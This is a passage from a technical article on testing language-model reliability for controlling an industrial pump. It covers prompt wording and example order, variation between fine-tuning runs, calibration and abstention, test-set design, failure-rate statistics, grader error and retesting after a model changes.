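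Early models were very sensitive to how a prompt presented its examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) showed that GPT-3's accuracy could range from near chance to near the best results of the time, depending on the format, choice and order of a few examples. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) found similar swings from changing the order alone. These measurements are now out of date, but they explain why researchers still test several versions of a prompt.

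Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general assistant tasks. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. The models differed substantially in how well they handled rewording, and the latest were generally only modestly better than earlier ones. Most models coped well when the researchers renamed data fields, changed date formats or made tools fail, so it is surprising that rewording an instruction, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", can still cause failures.

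Their score for this robustness is the accuracy on paraphrases divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. This score may not show changes that cancel out. If a model gets 90 of 100 cases right in both wordings, but eight cases change from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, it still scores 1. A plant should therefore compare answers case by case.

There is little evidence on how the order of worked examples affects the newest frontier models. In the most relevant recent result, Chung and colleagues found that order mattered more as the number of examples grew. Eight examples can appear in 40,320 orders, so an engineer can only test a sample. If the prompt is fixed, the engineer can choose an order that does well on one set of cases and then test it on another. If retrieval selects new examples for each request, the examples and their order change with the operator's wording,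 and a model that is sensitive to these changes will look inconsistent.

### Differences between training runs

Fine-tuning adds another source of variation, because two training runs on the same material produce different weights. The random seed determines the order of the training pairs and the starting values of LoRA's small matrices. The weights also depend on which pairs are chosen and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

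These influences interact. In the earlier calculation, one step on the 7.2 bar question raised the probability of "Open" to 50% for that question and to 47% at 4.5 bar, where "Open" is wrong. Doubling the learning rate would raise those figures to 80% and 75%. With steps that large, the answer at 4.5 bar depends heavily on which training pairs the model processed last, and the seed determines the order of the pairs.

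Few of the comparisons described so far separate these effects. Ghosh and colleagues give high variance between runs as one reason earlier comparisons of fine-tuning and in-context learning disagree. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trained three copies of its customer service agent independently but tested each only once, so the spread in scores mixes differences between the copies with randomness in the test, as the paper acknowledges.

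That randomness can be large. Suppose three fine-tuned pump models score 88%, 91% and 94% on 100 cases. If all three in fact had a 91% chance of success on every case, the standard deviation from luck alone would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{100}} \approx 2.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

The observed standard deviation is 3 points, so the copies may be equally good. Testing each copy several times would help separate the two sources. Relying on the average of the three is also a mistake, because the plant will install only one copy and needs to know how that one behaves.

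### Confidence and abstention

A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies, but its confidence may still not be useful. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong. That requires discrimination, which means that the model is less confident when it is wrong.

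Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The pump shows how much confidence a plant might need. Suppose that a wrong action costs L times as much as a needless call to the supervisor. The model should act on its own only if

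$$(1 - p)\,L < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{L}$$

where p is the probability that its action is right. If an error costs 100 times as much as a call, the model should act only above 99%. To check that "99% confident" means 99% and not 95%, the engineer needs hundreds of answers at that level of confidence.

Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident. Suppose experienced operators open the bypass first in 80% of borderline cases. On new examples, the average training loss is lowest when the model also gives that action a probability of 80%. But after many passes over the same examples, the model can lower the loss further by memorising each operator's choice and giving it a probability of nearly 100%. Training then no longer pushes the model to be less certain about the next borderline case. The confident errors of the small model trained on invented biographies fit this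 explanation, but they are indirect evidence. Researchers have yet to measure how much fine-tuning a large current model on a plant's rules would harm its calibration.

Whether a model abstains also depends on its training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model that learned to say "I don't know", while the one in *SkillCore* mostly stopped looking up information it needed.

Prompted models also often fail to recognise the limits of what they know. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* ranks assistants for car drivers and scores three kinds of task separately: ordinary tasks, tasks that lack a tool or piece of information the assistant needs, and tasks with an ambiguous request. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the ordinary tasks, 48% of those with something missing and 46% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-5 scored lower on ordinary tasks (66%) but higher when something was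 missing (60%). Success on tasks a model is equipped for is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle other tasks.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data in several stages, separates tasks on which the agent should go ahead, change course or stop. On the tasks that required a change of course, 11 of 13 agents never made every decision correctly in all three attempts. On each task where the agent should stop, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in all three attempts or failed in all three. Stopping and changing course seem to be separate abilities. The filter exception requires both, because the model has to keep the bypass closed and call the supervisor.

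### A test plan for the pump

A useful test gives each kind of case its own score. For the pump, the groups might be:

| Group | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen readings in normal running | 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 bar | The order set by the 6 bar limit |
| Filter change | 4 bar, and separately 7 bar | Call the supervisor and keep the bypass closed |
| Resembles the exception | Filter change finished yesterday, 7 bar | Open the bypass, then reduce speed |
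| Missing information | The pressure gauge has failed | State what is missing and give no order of steps |
| Outside the rule | A different pump, with no rule in the prompt | State that the rule does not apply |

Nandi and colleagues built a similar mixture into SOP-Bench, with cases on both sides of each decision, conditions at the limits and tasks that are meant to fail. The mixture should also include false statements by operators. In the banking test, about 4% of failures came from trusting a customer's claim without checking it against the system. An operator might similarly say that the filter change is finished when the maintenance log shows it is still under way.

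Test cases must not appear in the prompt or the training data. In December 2025 the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard withdrew all results from one few-shot agent because the worked examples in its prompt included cases from the test. The same problem can arise gradually. If an engineer rewrites the prompt after each failure and retests it on the same cases, a perfect score may only mean that the prompt now suits those cases, so the final measurement needs new ones.

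How many cases are enough depends on the failure rate that the plant can accept. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in 300 independent trials is $(1-f)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If the model passes all 300 trials, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With one failure, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. If operators slow the pump down ten times a day, a 1% failure rate would mean an error every ten days on average. That might be acceptable if an operator checks each answer, but not if the model controls the pump.

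The limit holds only for cases like those in the test. If one slowdown in a hundred happens during a filter change, 300 cases drawn at random from the plant's records will include about three filter changes. Even if the model passes all three, its failure rate on filter changes could still be as high as 63%. To get the same 1% limit for filter changes, the engineer needs 300 filter-change cases, varied in pressure, wording and circumstances.

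Repeating the same cases is no substitute for testing distinct ones. Suppose a model always fails on one situation in twenty. A test of 300 different situations has a negligible chance of missing the fault. Running ten situations 30 times each also gives 300 trials, but there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is a failing one, in which case the model would pass every trial.

Repeats and rewordings therefore belong in a separate part of the test. The engineer could take 50 situations from all the groups, write four versions of each and run every version eight times, which makes 1,600 runs. One version might give the pressure as 610 kilopascals instead of 6.1 bar, and another might mention the filter change only at the end of a long message. For each situation, the engineer would record whether all 32 answers were right. If some were wrong, the pattern would show whether one wording always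 fails or the answers vary between identical runs.

A grader's error rate has to be lower than the failure rate it measures. *Bank-World* (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 banking tasks, and had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol grade the same attempts. The two graders disagreed on 2.2% of single-turn attempts and 1.4% of multi-turn attempts about whether the agent had completed the task. That is good agreement, but a grader with an error rate of that size could not confirm a failure rate below 1%. The pump has few possible actions, so the engineer can have the model choose from a fixed list and check the choice with ordinary software.

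The same test works for both methods if the prompted and fine-tuned models receive the same cases. To detect forgetting after fine-tuning, the engineer should also ask about other equipment.

### Retesting after a change of model

A plant cannot assume that its model will stay the same. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash while Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test. Before they ran the final evaluation, Google had deprecated that model and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A plant that had tested its pump prompt on 3.5 could have been using 3.6 without changing anything itself.

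An engineer who switches to a new model can reuse the prompt from in-context learning, but the old test results do not apply to the new model. The engineer cannot reuse a LoRA update, because it was computed as an addition to one particular set of weights. The engineer can reuse the training pairs, but has to train a new update and test it from the beginning.

A newer model is not always more reliable, as GPT-5.2's results on CL-bench showed, and neither is a larger one. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon was right on all 16 tries in 85.8% of families, compared with 80.5% for the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon. Settings also affect reliability. On *ShellBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra's average success was 50.0% at the lowest reasoning effort and 63.3% at the highest, so changing a setting to save money also calls for a new test.

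The models should again be compared case by case. Suppose the old model failed 12 of 1,200 cases and the new one fails nine. If the old model's errors were all needless calls to the supervisor, but the new model's include opening the bypass during a filter change, the plant should keep the old model while the engineer looks for the cause. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests over time even when the model has not changed, because the databases, tools and data formats around it change. For example, a new pump gauge that reports kilopascals would be enough reason to repeat the test.
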